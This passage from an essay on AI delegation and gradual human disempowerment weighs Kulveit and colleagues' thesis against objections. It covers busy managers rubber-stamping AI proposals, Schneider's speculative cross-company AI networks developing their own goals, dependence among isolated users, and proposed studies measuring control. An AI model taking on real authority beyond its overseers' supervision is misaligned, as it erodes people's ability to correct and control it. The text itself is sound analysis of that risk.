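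A whole society would find it harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies that resist AI to lose to those that don't. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses them of describing only the feedback that makes matters worse and ignoring the conflicts in which people organise and push back. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by making everyone withdraw their money.

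Jedlička has a point, since the users who protested the removal of GPT-4o did get OpenAI to bring it back, though only for about six months. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the danger and act together. They answer that AI would weaken people's means of acting, because companies that profited from it would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Past resistance can't settle the matter, because strikes worked when employers needed the strikers, and the dispute is about what would happen if employers no longer needed them.

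### Companies or AI systems?

Another objection is that any power people lose goes to the companies that make AI, not to AI. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users depend on a few models, so an update to one of them could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns with the best AI could defeat rivals who have a stronger case. In both examples, a group of people gains power over other people.

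That is probably the better description of most cases so far. But the distinction between formal and real authority applies inside companies too. If managers approve whatever an AI system proposes because they have no time to look into it, the company keeps the right to decide, but the system has the real authority. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise it closely.

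Schneider (2024) argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that AI systems, apps and their users are joining into networks that could develop goals of their own, with each user both feeding the network and responding to it. Systems owned by different companies might organise themselves into a network that none of those companies controls. Schneider admits that it is hard to tell whether such a network exists yet, but she expects one within five to ten years if present trends continue. Her claim is much more speculative than the example of the busy managers, which does not depend on a new kind of mind.

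Whether the company or the system has the power matters most to a regulator. If an assistant steers people towards surgery because its maker earns a commission, a ban on commissions could solve the problem, but if the cause is an accident of training, the problem might continue even after the company tries to correct it.

### People who never had an expert to ask

Delegation can also give people power they never had. Suppose another woman has a bad knee but no friend who is a nurse, and can't easily see a doctor. Without help, she has only a 10 per cent chance of finding out which treatment suits her, so her expected benefit is 0.1. With the better assistant it rises to 0.61, even if *a* is only 0.6. The assistant that left the first woman worse off raises this woman's expected benefit about sixfold. Its real authority over her goes from nothing to 0.86, but she has far more control over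 her knee than before.

Bye and Kuhlmann make the related point that some isolated people, and others who find ordinary social contact difficult, often have to choose between talking to an AI and talking to no one.

This seems the best reason not to treat every gain in an assistant's authority as a loss for its user. But people with nobody else to ask would also suffer most if the assistant changed. In Sharma and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the conversations showing moderate or severe dependence on Claude came from people whose other support had collapsed. Taking the assistant away could seriously harm these people, and so could leaving them unprotected against whoever controls it.

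### Doctors, pension funds and governments

People delegated decisions to experts and institutions long before AI existed. A patient accepts her surgeon's plan, a saver lets a pension fund pick her shares, and voters leave fishing quotas to a ministry. Aghion and Tirole based their model on such relationships, and their reasoning doesn't depend on the subordinate being a machine.

Societies have had a long time to put checks on these institutions, though. Sharma and colleagues note that the medical profession dealt with doctors' power over patients by training doctors in ethics and making respect for patients' choices a central principle. Governments could make similar rules for AI companies, so part of the present difference may exist only because the companies are new.

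An institution's staff, like the nurse who objects to her hospital's robot, can refuse an order, and this check on power would be harder to reproduce with AI. An AI system might also refuse if its developer had trained it to, but the check would then depend on the developer. The comparison with older institutions is therefore less reassuring if AI replaces the people who work in them than if it advises them.

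### What evidence would help

Counting how often people use AI can't settle these disputes, because it doesn't show who controlled the decisions. Researchers could measure control more directly with a low-stakes choice, such as a phone contract. They would ask people what they cared about most, then have an AI assistant recommend a contract that fitted those priorities badly. The share of people who turned it down would show how much control they had kept, and testing the same people again after a year would show whether they were losing it. Another group should get the same bad recommendations from a human adviser, to check whether people defer to any confident source.

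Researchers could test whether people can stop using AI by paying a random group of regular users to give it up for a month. The freedom to stop would be valuable if they soon made decisions as well as they had with AI, and less valuable if they struggled or had nobody else to ask. Comparing users who had other advisers at the start with those who had none would show who gains most from delegation and who becomes most dependent on it.

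Looking at who benefits from an AI assistant's mistakes would help to show who had gained power. If the mistakes regularly earned money for the company behind the assistant, that would suggest the company had gained it. A shift of power to the company would be harder to infer from mistakes that cost it money and continued after it had tried to remove them.

For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income and the share of major business decisions that AI mostly makes. These figures would measure how far AI had replaced people, but not whether institutions had begun to serve them worse. To test that, researchers would have to compare countries where taxes on wages had shrunk with countries where they hadn't, and see whether governments in the first group took less notice of what voters wanted. If they took just as much notice, the argument for gradual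 disempowerment would lose one of its main supports. Testing Jedlička's confidence in resistance would mean finding out whether workers and voters could still force a change after employers had stopped needing most of them.
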